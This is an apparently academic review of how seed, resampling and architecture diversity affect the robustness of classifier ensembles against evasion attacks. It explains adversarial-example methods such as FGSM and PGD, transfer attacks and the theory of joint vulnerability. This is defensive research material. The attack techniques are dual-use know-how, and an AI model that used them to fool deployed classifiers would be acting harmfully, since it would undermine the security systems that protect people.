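# Random seeds, resampled training data and different architectures as sources of diversity in classifier ensembles under evasion attack

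## Evasion attacks, ensembles and the three sources of difference

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into a single decision. It usually makes fewer mistakes than its members do alone, because they err on different inputs and the others outweigh a member that is wrong. This benefit depends on the members being different, since copies of one network all make the same mistakes.

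In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, without altering the training data or the classifier. An input changed in this way, within a stated limit, is called an adversarial example. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces such attacks on spam filters back to 2004 and lists face recognition and malware detection among later targets. An ensemble resists the attack if one altered input does not fool most of its members, so its designer needs members that do not share weaknesses. Three common ways to make members differ are to train each from a new random seed, train each on a different resample of the data, or give each a different network design.

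### How the attacks work

Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Most work on images uses the max norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, let each value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, judged that viewers see changes of up to 16 on that scale as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

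Other fields need different limits on what an attacker can change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, suggest counting the words a spammer can change before the message loses its meaning. They also point out that an attacker disguising a malicious PDF can add content but cannot feasibly remove any.

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of the input $x$. The attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the input to raise the same number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as roughly a straight line for a small change $\delta$:

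$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \delta^{\top} \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel. Under the max norm every pixel has its own allowance, so the best move under this approximation pushes each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

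The attack requires one gradient computation. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. If the weights are of similar size, the same $\epsilon$ has about four times the effect on a small colour image of 3,072 values as on a 784-pixel handwritten digit.

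A deep network is only roughly linear, though, and a direction that raises the loss at $x$ may stop raising it a short way off. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

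Clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and ran $\min(\epsilon+4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps. For a budget of $\epsilon = 8$, that is ten steps, two more than it takes to move a pixel to the edge of the allowed region.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) runs the same loop but replaces the clipping with a general projection back into the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also started it from random points inside that region, so that the outcome would not depend on one unlucky starting point. The names BIM and PGD overlap in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, defines BIM as PGD under the max norm without the random start. *Adversarial Robustness of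 Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

All of these methods search for adversarial inputs and can miss some that exist. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but they could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a classifier still gets right, is therefore always relative to a particular attack and budget, and a better search may lower it.

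### What the attacker knows

All of these attacks need a gradient, and when the target is an ensemble, it matters a great deal which model's gradient the attacker can compute. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system and black-box if she knows little or nothing about it except, perhaps, its outputs for her queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

Biggio and colleagues describe how an attacker with limited knowledge of a classifier can attack it. She collects data of the same kind as the target's training data and trains a substitute classifier on it. If she can query the target, she labels the data with the target's answers so that the substitute imitates it more closely. She then crafts inputs to fool the substitute and submits them to the target. This is a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that inputs that fool one model also fool the other.

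An attacker facing an ensemble may have only a substitute of this sort. She may instead know one member exactly, for example because its developer published it, or she may know every member and the rule that combines them, which permits a whole-ensemble attack. In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) computed some attacks from one member's gradient and others from the average gradient of all ten members.

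The kind of diversity an ensemble needs depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker knows only one member, it is enough that most of the others don't share that member's weakness. An attacker who knows all the members can search for a change that fools most of them at once, so diversity helps only if such changes are rare or hard to find. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that attackers seldom obtain a trained model's parameters, but treats the perfect-knowledge case as useful because it gives an upper bound on the damage. This bound holds only if the attacker's search is effective.

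Real attackers may not compute gradients. NIST describes a case in which people cropped, masked and blurred images to get them past a commercial ensemble that detects phishing pages.

### Voting and averaging

Under majority voting each member names a class and the class with the most votes wins. Under probability averaging each member $i$ gives a probability to every class, and the ensemble picks the class with the highest mean over its $k$ members:

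$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y \mid x, \theta_i)$$

Researchers do not always distinguish voting from averaging. Strauss and colleagues write that their classifiers vote, but the rule they define is averaging.

Majority voting and averaging can give different results under the same attack. Suppose an ensemble has three members and two classes, and an altered image leads two members to give the correct class 55% and the third to give it 5%. The vote is still correct by two to one, but the average is 38%, so the averaging ensemble is wrong. The attack fooled only one member, but that member's confidence in the wrong class outweighs the other two members' slight preference for the correct one. If the members instead give the correct class 45%, 45% and 95%, the vote is wrong and the average, at 62%, is correct.

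So an attacker defeats a two-class vote with an odd number of members exactly when it fools most of them. For an ensemble that averages its members' outputs, this condition is only a fair approximation. With more than two classes, if six of ten members go wrong but name six different classes, the four correct votes still win, so it also matters whether the fooled members agree on the same wrong answer.

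### New random seeds

A training run uses random numbers in several places. In the networks of Goodfellow and colleagues, the seed determined the initial weights, the choice of examples for each small training batch, and the dropout masks, which switch off random units during training. To get seed diversity, a developer changes the seed and keeps the design, data and training settings the same. This takes no new code, and because every member learns from the full training set, the method doesn't reduce any member's accuracy. Like any ensemble of ten similar networks, ten members need ten times the training of a single network, and ten times the memory and computation in use.

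For some models a new seed changes nothing. Suppose the training loss $L(\theta)$ is strictly convex, as it is for logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights. Then for any two different settings $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$,

$$L\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_b\right) < \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta_a) + \tfrac{1}{2}L(\theta_b)$$

A strictly convex loss has only one minimum, because if two different parameter settings both reached the lowest possible loss, the point halfway between them would have an even lower loss, which is impossible. Training that runs to completion reaches that minimum from any starting point. Grefenstette and colleagues conclude that, with convex training, ensemble members that share a design and data should all end up with the same parameters.

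The loss of a neural network is not convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function or the loss. If the loss were convex, the weights halfway between the two versions would have a loss no higher than theirs. But at that halfway point the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit and will generally fit the data worse. The loss therefore has separate valleys, and the initial weights and the order of the batches determine which one a training run descends into.

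Two networks that differ only by an exchange of hidden units have different weights but compute the same function, so any input that fools one also fools the other. Different seeds therefore make an ensemble more diverse only to the extent that training reaches minima that compute different functions, and we cannot tell from this symmetry alone how often that happens.

### Bootstrap samples

Bootstrap diversity comes from training each ensemble member on a different random sample of the data. For each member, the developer draws $m$ items at random from a training set of $m$ items, returning each item before drawing the next. The statistician Breiman published this method in 1996 and named it bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. The members share an architecture and, in principle, can also share a seed.

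Some items come up several times in such a sample and others never. A single draw misses a given item with probability $1 - 1/m$. The draws are independent, so all $m$ of them miss it with probability $(1-1/m)^m$, and the expected share of distinct items that the sample contains is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m \;\longrightarrow\; 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632$$

The limit follows from $m \ln(1 - 1/m) \to -1$ as $m$ grows. The share approaches it quickly, falling from 65.1% for ten items to 63.4% for a hundred. With a training set of 50,000 images, each member is trained on about 31,600 different ones.

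A bootstrap sample holds $m$ items, like the original set, so a training pass takes just as long, but more than a third of the distinct examples are missing. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) attributes the lower accuracy of bagged deep networks to this loss. In the experiments of Strauss and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, single networks trained on bootstrap samples classified about 78% of unaltered images correctly, against about 80% for networks trained on the full data.

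The samples also overlap substantially. An item has a probability of $0.632^2$, or about 40%, of appearing in both of two given samples, and in an ensemble of ten, the typical image is used to train six members. Whether such a partial change in the data produces different classifiers depends on the learning method. Breiman called a method unstable if a small change in the training set can greatly change the result. He counted neural networks and decision trees as unstable. He counted nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by the training items closest to it, as stable, and bagging does little for stable methods.

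Resampling can add diversity to an ensemble of convex models but reseeding cannot, because the single minimum depends on the training data and not on the seed. *Why M Heads are Better than One* similarly says that random initial weights alone give too little diversity when models are convex or shallow.

### Different designs

Architecture diversity comes from making small or large changes to the model's design while keeping the task and training data the same. Strauss and colleagues gave some members extra filters or an additional convolutional layer, and they describe the resulting designs as similar. A more varied ensemble might combine a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image; a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others; and a decision tree, which applies a chain of threshold tests to single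 features. A result from adding one layer is weak evidence about an ensemble this varied.

Larger architectural differences take more work to introduce. An extra layer needs hardly any new work, while a new model family needs its own code and tuning, and adds a weak member to the ensemble if it suits the task badly. Larger differences also make it harder to measure whether members share a weakness. An ordinary decision tree has no useful gradient because its output changes in jumps, so an attacker cannot run FGSM or PGD on it directly and has to use a substitute model or a different search method. If a tree survives a gradient attack, it may lack the other members' weakness, or the attack may have been unsuited to trees.

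### Mixed sources

Experiments rarely isolate the three sources. Strauss and colleagues use random initial weights in every ensemble they build, so their bagged networks differ in both seed and training data, and their networks with different architectures also differ in seed. Comparing either group with the networks that differ only in seed shows what resampling or changing the architecture adds to seed diversity, but not what either would do alone.

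The effect of bagging can be separated from that of the initial weights. *Why M Heads are Better than One* tests bagged networks that start from identical weights, as well as networks that differ in both training data and initial weights. Separating the effect of architecture from that of the initial weights is hardly possible, even in principle, because a network with an extra layer has weights that the smaller network lacks. The two cannot start from the same point, even with the same seed number.

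With that caution, the question about the three sources can be put exactly. Let $f_1, \dots, f_k$ be the members, and call an input $x$ with correct label $y$ jointly vulnerable if

$$\text{there is one } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ such that } f_i(x+\delta) \ne y \text{ for more than } k/2 \text{ of the members}$$

The same $\delta$ has to work on all of those members. Even if every member has adversarial examples near $x$, as ordinary networks usually do, the ensemble can still be safe there if no single $\delta$ fools most of them. Which source of difference leaves the fewest jointly vulnerable inputs for a given budget and a given loss of ordinary accuracy?

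## What the theory says about shared vulnerability

If altered inputs fool each of two ensemble members 30% of the time, they may fool both at once anywhere from 0% to 30% of the time. Shared vulnerability depends on how often the two members fail on the same input, which their separate failure rates don't determine.

### Two members that fail together

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that an altered input fools each member, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that both fail:

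$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

The formula for the probability that both members fail is exact. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if member $i$ fails and 0 if it does not. Both fail when $Z_1Z_2 = 1$, so the probability of this is the mean of $Z_1Z_2$. That mean equals the product of the two individual means plus the covariance, which is the correlation $\rho$ times the standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$.

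If each of two members fails on 30% of altered inputs, they fail together on 9% of inputs when the correlation between their failures is $\rho = 0$, 19.5% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 27.9% at $\rho = 0.9$. The second member therefore correctly classifies 70% of the inputs that fool the first when failures are independent, 35% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 7% at $\rho = 0.9$. A negative correlation would be better than independence, and at $\rho = -0.43$ these two members would never fail together.

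Correlations are hard to compare across pairs with different failure rates. If one member fails on 30% of inputs and the other on 10%, they can fail together on at most 10%, which caps $\rho$ at 0.51. This affects bagged members, which tend to be less accurate than members trained on the full data.

Correlations between pairs of members also do not determine the error rate of a majority vote. For example, three members might each fail on 30% of inputs, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. The majority is then wrong on 19.5% of inputs if the third member fails whenever two do, but on 40.5% if no member ever fails alone, which is worse than a single member. Independent failures would give 21.6%, so a correlated ensemble can do slightly better than an independent one.

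### Independent failures and the attacker's choice

Many equally good members look like a strong defence if their failures are independent. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study Rashomon sets, which contain all the models of a given kind that perform almost as well as the best one. They consider a majority vote of $k$ such models, with $k$ odd, and suppose that an altered input fools each of them with probability at most $p < 1/2$. If the failures are independent, then

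$$\Pr(\text{majority fails}) \le \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k$$

The number in the brackets is below 1, so the bound falls exponentially with the number of members. For $p = 0.3$, the bound is 77% with three members, 38% with eleven and 0.015% with 101. The true probabilities are lower, at 21.6% with three members and 7.8% with eleven.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a version for correlated failures. If no pair has a correlation above $\rho$ in size, the probability that the majority fails is at most

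$$\frac{V}{V + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2}, \qquad V = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here $V$ is an upper limit on the variance of the share of members that fail. As the ensemble grows, $V$ shrinks towards $p(1-p)\rho$ rather than zero, so the bound also stays above zero. For $p = 0.3$, the bound levels off at 34% if $\rho = 0.1$ and at 72% if $\rho = 0.5$. A simpler argument gives a bound of 60% whatever the correlation, because if most members failed together on more than 60% of inputs, the average member would fail on more than 30%. At this failure rate, the correlation-based bound for a very large ensemble is therefore tighter only if $\rho$ is below about 0.29.

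Is independence plausible? Some inputs lie close to another class and are easy to push over for any sensible classifier, and this alone correlates the failures. Suppose that all members come from one training recipe with different seeds, and that the attacker alters inputs by a rule that takes no account of these particular members. Let $v(x)$ be the probability that the altered version of $x$ fools a network freshly trained by this recipe. For a given $x$ the members then fail independently, because their seeds are independent. Across inputs, however, their covariance is

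$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z_1, Z_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[v(x)^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}[v(x)]\right)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(v(x))$$

The failures are uncorrelated only if every input is equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that half the inputs fool 60% of such networks and the other half fool none. A single member fails on 30% of inputs, and the correlation between members is 0.43. In a large ensemble, most members will almost always be fooled on the vulnerable half, so majority voting raises the failure rate across all inputs from 30% to nearly 50%.

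The attacker's ability to choose among perturbations further weakens the premise. In the theorem, a fixed rule produces one perturbation for each input, and all members receive the result. A capable attacker instead looks for the perturbation that fools the most members. Suppose that any single candidate fools each of eleven members independently with probability 0.3. One candidate then defeats the vote 7.8% of the time. If the attacker tests ten unrelated candidates, at least one succeeds 56% of the time, and with a hundred candidates, at least one succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

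Adding members raises the number of candidates the attacker needs to test, and under these assumptions the increase is exponential. But the attacker also has many candidates available. For a colour image of 3,072 values, there are $2^{3072}$ perturbations that change every value by the maximum allowed. Neighbouring perturbations have similar effects, so this large supply helps blind testing less than the calculation implies. An attacker who knows the members can follow a gradient instead of testing blindly.

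Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target several models at once, but they expect this to be difficult because attacking several diverse models takes a lot of computation and a perturbation that works on all of them may not exist. The computation argument applies better to the decision trees in their main experiments than to neural networks. Attacking the average of ten networks takes about ten times as many gradient computations as attacking one, and Strauss and colleagues ran such attacks years ago. Experiments are needed to determine whether shared perturbations exist.

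### An attack made on one member

Many experiments study a weaker attacker who computes perturbations on a single member. Take a vote of three, and suppose the attack always fools the member it was made on. It then needs only one of the other two. If each of them falls with probability $t$, the transfer rate, and the two transfers are independent, the vote fails with probability

$$1 - (1-t)^2$$

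With a transfer rate of 0.9, the attack on the small ensemble succeeds with probability 0.99. With a rate of only 0.3, it still succeeds about half the time (0.51), because the attacker starts with one of the two votes it needs.

Larger ensembles reduce this head start. With eleven members, the attacker must fool at least five of the other ten. If transfers are independent and succeed at a rate of 0.3, that happens only 15% of the time. At a rate of 0.9, the vote fails almost every time with any of these ensemble sizes. Extra members therefore help against this attacker only if most transfers fail.

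In the vote of three, correlation between the two untouched members makes the attack less successful at a given transfer rate. The attacker needs to fool only one of them, and correlated members give it fewer separate chances. At a transfer rate of 0.3, the attack defeats the vote on 51% of inputs if the two members fail independently, but on 30% if they always fail together. Similarity to the attacked member raises the transfer rate, however, so this doesn't mean the designer should want similar members. A single average correlation for the whole ensemble can hide these opposite effects.

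Diversity can also help the attacker. An attacker without access to any ensemble member can compute the attack on several substitute models at once. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the diversity of those substitutes affects the chance of fooling an unknown target.

### Three questions about the same ensemble

An experimenter can test whether each member fails when attacked separately, whether members fail on the same altered input, or whether the whole system fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate these questions for the filters, classifiers and other safeguards that developers place around language models. They found that the safeguards' failures were not independent, but could not attribute the overlap to particular pairings of safeguards. Their distinction also applies to ensembles of image classifiers.

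Let two linear classifiers have weight vectors of length 1 that meet at an angle $\varphi$, and let an input lie at distance 1 from both decision boundaries, on the correct side. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$. If she targets one classifier, she moves the input straight towards its boundary, and the classifier misclassifies it once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1.

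Hsu and colleagues work out what such a move does to another linear model. With weight vectors of length 1, the input comes closer to the other boundary by

$$\epsilon \cos\varphi$$

At a right angle this is zero, so the attack on one classifier never fools the other, whatever the budget. An attacker who wants both moves the input diagonally between the two directions and reaches both boundaries at a distance of

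$$\frac{1}{\cos(\varphi/2)}$$

If the angle is 90 degrees, defeating both classifiers takes a perturbation of size 1.41. With a budget of 1.5, an attack on either classifier succeeds but does not transfer to the other, while an attack on the pair always succeeds. An experimenter who measured only transfer would report perfect diversity, although defeating both classifiers takes a budget only 41% larger than defeating one. The extra budget is only 15% at 60 degrees and 100% at 120 degrees.

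Under the max norm, fooling two classifiers at once can take no larger a perturbation than fooling one. Suppose that one classifier reads only the first pixel of an image and the other only the second. Their weight vectors are at right angles, and an attack on one does not affect the other. But the max norm lets the attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, so she can fool both classifiers with the same $\epsilon$ that fools either one. Ensemble members that rely on different parts of an image could thus pass every transfer test and still offer little protection against an attack on the whole ensemble.

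Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the success rates of attacks on separate members do not bound how often those members fail on shared inputs, and that neither figure bounds how often the assembled system fails. Their safeguards run in sequence, and one layer can change the next one's input. In a plain vote, all members receive the same input. If no perturbation of $x$ within the budget fools a particular member, no shared perturbation within that budget can fool it either. An input can therefore be jointly vulnerable only if most members are separately vulnerable there. Real attacks miss some perturbations, so measured figures may not satisfy even this condition. Under averaging, one confidently wrong member can be enough to make the ensemble wrong, as an earlier example showed.

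### Splitting the loss under attack

For ordinary inputs there is an exact formula for how much the differences between members are worth. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1994 for members that output numbers and an ensemble $\bar f$ that averages them. Under squared loss,

$$\left(\bar f(x)-y\right)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \left(f_j(x)-y\right)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \left(f_j(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

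If the right answer is 1 and two members output 0.6 and 1.2, their average squared loss is 0.10. Each differs from their mean of 0.9 by 0.3, so the second term is 0.09 and the ensemble's loss is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01.

An attack complicates this because the worst perturbation for one member is usually not the worst for another or for the average. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, derive a similar split by treating each member's output as linear within the perturbation budget, as FGSM does with the loss.

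Under this first-order approximation, an attacker can shift the output by at most $\epsilon$ times the size of the gradient. The right measure of size depends on the limit on the perturbation. For a Euclidean limit it is the gradient's ordinary length, and for the max norm it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Writing $\|\cdot\|_*$ for this measure, the worst-case loss of any model $f$ is

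$$\max_{\delta}\left(f(x+\delta)-y\right)^2 \approx \left(|f(x)-y| + \epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\right)^2$$

Guo and colleagues apply this to the members and to the ensemble and subtract. The ensemble's worst-case loss equals the members' average worst-case loss minus three terms:

$$\text{prediction diversity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left(f_j(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

$$\text{gradient diversity} = \frac{\epsilon^2}{m}\sum_j \left(\|\nabla f_j(x)\|_*^2 - \|\nabla \bar f(x)\|_*^2\right)$$

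$$\text{cross diversity} = \frac{2\epsilon}{m}\sum_j \left(\|\nabla f_j(x)\|_*\,|f_j(x)-y| - \|\nabla \bar f(x)\|_*\,|\bar f(x)-y|\right)$$

Prediction diversity comes from the 1994 formula. Gradient diversity is large when the members' gradients are large but cancel when averaged. Cross diversity combines gradients with errors, and grows when members with large errors also have large gradients while the ensemble's own error and gradient are both small.

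In the formula, the gradient diversity term grows with the square of the perturbation budget, while the prediction diversity term stays the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradients matter most for large perturbations. But the formula uses a linear approximation, which gets worse the further the input moves. It therefore gives gradients the most weight at large perturbations, where it is least reliable for deep networks.

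Earlier methods for building diverse ensembles often measured diversity by the cosine of the angle between members' gradients. Guo and colleagues show with a small counterexample that this is not enough. They take an input with two features, $x = (1, 0)$, a correct output of 1 and a Euclidean budget of 2. One ensemble contains

$$f_1(x) = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_2(x) = x_1 - 3x_2$$

and the other contains

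$$f_3(x) = ab\,x_1 + b\,x_2, \qquad f_4(x) = ab\,x_1 - b\,x_2$$

with $a \approx 0.618$ and $b \approx 1.987$. All four functions are linear, so the first-order formula is exact here.

In the first ensemble, both members correctly output 1 at $x$. Their gradients, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$, have lengths $\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, so their worst-case losses are $(2\sqrt{2})^2 = 8$ and $(2\sqrt{10})^2 = 40$, which average 24. The members' outputs average to $x_1 - x_2$, whose gradient has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is 8.

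In the second ensemble, both members output 1.228, an error of 0.228, and both gradients have length 2.336. Each member's worst-case loss is $(0.228 + 2 \times 2.336)^2$, which is again 24. Averaging the two members cancels the second feature and leaves $1.228\,x_1$, whose worst-case loss is $(0.228 + 2 \times 1.228)^2 \approx 7.2$.

| | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $f_3$ and $f_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | −0.447 | −0.447 |
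| Average worst-case loss of members | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.79 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.01 |
| Worst-case loss of ensemble | 8 | 7.20 |

The angles are the same, but the lengths of the gradients and the members' errors differ. The second ensemble has slightly less gradient diversity and still does better, because of its cross diversity.

The split is bookkeeping, however, and a high diversity score does not by itself mean a robust ensemble. Add any function to $f_1$ and subtract the same function from $f_2$, and their average stays exactly as it was. If the change makes the members worse, the average member loss and the total diversity rise by equal amounts. Under the approximation, the ensemble's loss depends only on its own error and its own gradient. A designer therefore needs to know how far averaging shrinks the gradient. For $k$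 members whose gradients have equal length and a cosine of $c$ between every pair, the Euclidean length of the average gradient is the members' length multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

With ten members, this is 0.32 for gradients at right angles, 0.74 for a cosine of 0.5 and 0.95 for a cosine of 0.9. If $c$ is positive, it stays above $\sqrt{c}$ no matter how many members are added, so shared gradient directions limit the benefit of a larger ensemble much as correlated failures do.

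Squared loss suits regression better than classification. Guo and colleagues derive a similar split for two-class classifiers under cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Only gradient diversity and cross diversity remain in this version. Their ensemble averages the members' raw scores before converting them to probabilities, so the result does not directly apply to ensembles that average probabilities or vote.

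Guo and colleagues prove that computing the diversity exactly, without the approximation, is NP-hard even for two networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the networks, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

Their proof turns a logical formula into a network $g$ whose inputs stand for the formula's true-or-false variables. An attacker can push the network's output to its maximum only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and finding out whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem. They then add one more input, $x_0$, and build two members:

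$$f_1 = \min(g(x), x_0), \qquad f_2 = \min(g(x), -x_0)$$

with $x_0$ clipped to the same range as $g$. If the formula can be satisfied, an attacker can drive either member to its maximum. She can never do so for both at once, because one needs a high $x_0$ and the other a low one, and their average never rises above zero. Computing the exact diversity would therefore reveal whether the formula can be satisfied.

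NP-hardness applies to finding exact answers in the worst case, so useful estimates may still be possible for the networks people train. The hardness also explains why experiments rely on attacks that may miss the worst perturbation.

### Gradient similarity and smoothness

Orthogonal gradients at $x$ are weak evidence about how two models behave a short distance away. Two decision boundaries can wind around each other, staying close together everywhere but running in different directions at almost every point. Small perturbations then cross both boundaries. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) use this picture in *TRS* to argue that low gradient similarity prevents transfer only if the models are also smooth.

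They call a model $\beta$-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance that the input moves. A linear loss has $\beta = 0$. They consider an attack made on a model $F$ that tries to force a chosen wrong class $y_t$ within a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$. The attack transfers to $G$ if both models classify the original input correctly and both assign the altered one to $y_t$. For two $\beta$-smooth models they prove that

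$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives for the label $y_t$ on an unaltered input. $B$ is an upper limit on the length of the loss gradients, and $S$ is the highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

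The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. A perturbation that must work against both models is limited by the model it affects less, so the best it can do is point halfway between the two gradients, as in the example of the two linear classifiers. The term $\beta\epsilon^2$ allows for gradients that change direction as the input moves.

To illustrate the relative weight of the terms with invented numbers, suppose both average losses are 0.1, with $\ell_{\min} = 4$, $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The upper bound on transfer is then 13% for identical gradients and 11% for gradients at right angles. Raising $\beta$ to 1.5 increases the right-angle bound to 25%. The angle therefore makes a modest difference to this bound, and a loss of smoothness can easily outweigh it.

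The bound is also informative when the two models are the same. Transfer then just means that the attack succeeds, so a low bound means that the attack usually fails. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for models that already resist small perturbations. If gradients are large, the denominator is negative and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem does not strictly apply to networks with ReLU units, because their gradients can jump between neighbouring inputs and no finite $\beta$ can bound a jump.

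Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on transfer as well. They describe it as having the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1-S'}$$

where $S'$ is the lowest cosine between the gradients at any input, and $C$ and $k$ here depend on the models separately. The more similar the gradients, the more transfer is guaranteed, as long as $C$ is positive. Both bounds use extreme values over all possible inputs, so an average cosine measured on test images cannot simply replace $S$ or $S'$. Yang and colleagues went on to build a training method from the upper bound, which penalises similar gradients and rough losses together.

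### Seeds, samples and designs

None of these results treats the source of difference between ensemble members as a variable. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, come closest to a general argument that a second member helps. They study pairs of inputs that are close together but belong to different classes and are hard for adversarially trained networks to separate. They prove that, under several conditions on curvature and accuracy, two networks combined make fewer errors on such pairs, on average, than one network. The networks all come from one family and have the same number of layers, and the theorem does not distinguish between the ways training could make them differ.

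The argument about easy and hard inputs does separate the sources in one respect. Members trained from different seeds are independent products of a single recipe, and so are members trained on independent bootstrap samples. Their covariance is the variance of $v(x)$, which is never negative. Averaged over many training runs, neither method can do better than independent failures against an attack that ignores the particular members. For two different designs $A$ and $B$, the covariance is instead

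$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(v_A(x), v_B(x)\right)$$

and this can be negative. Suppose that half the inputs fool 60% of networks of design $A$ and none of design $B$, and the other half do the reverse. Each network fails on 30% of inputs, but a pair with one of each design never fails together. Two networks of the same design would fail together on 18%.

This gives different designs a greater possible benefit, but we can't tell from the mathematics whether real designs achieve any of it. If both designs learn the same weak features from the same training data, $v_A$ and $v_B$ may be almost equal, in which case a mixed pair is no better than two seeds. The argument also doesn't apply if the attacker computes the perturbation on the ensemble members themselves.

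With a strictly convex loss, members trained from different seeds are identical, so their failures have a correlation of exactly 1. Training on bootstrap samples can lower that correlation. For deep networks, either method could give the lower correlation, but resampling can also make each member fail more often, which the correlation alone does not show. Suppose that members trained from different seeds fail on 30% of altered inputs with a correlation of 0.5, and that bagged members fail on 35% with a correlation of 0.4. Two bagged members then fail together on 21.4% of altered inputs, compared with 19.5% for two members trained from different seeds, even though the bagged members' failures are less correlated.

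How often members disagree on unaltered inputs is the easiest difference to measure, but it is only loosely connected to shared vulnerability. Hsu and colleagues show that if two models disagree on 20% of the altered inputs, their error rates on those inputs differ by at most 20 percentage points. A member therefore can't escape an attack on another member unless the two disagree on the altered inputs. Disagreement on unaltered inputs is not enough. Two linear classifiers with parallel boundaries disagree about every unaltered input between the boundaries, yet the same direction of attack works against both. Hsu and colleagues still used disagreement on unaltered inputs as a stand-in in their experiments, because it does not depend on the attack. Among sparse decision trees, they found that those that disagreed more with the best tree were more resistant to attacks on that tree.

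## How far members differ on ordinary inputs

Researchers can check whether networks trained from different seeds compute different functions by comparing two networks' answers on the same ordinary test images.

### Networks that differ only in seed

The simplest measure is disagreement, the share of test images to which two networks give different labels. However, a network can disagree with a better one just by making more errors. For example, a network might label 80% of images correctly, while a damaged copy gets a further 10% of the images wrong and labels the rest as the original does. The two disagree on 10% of images, even though the copy corrects none of the original's errors.

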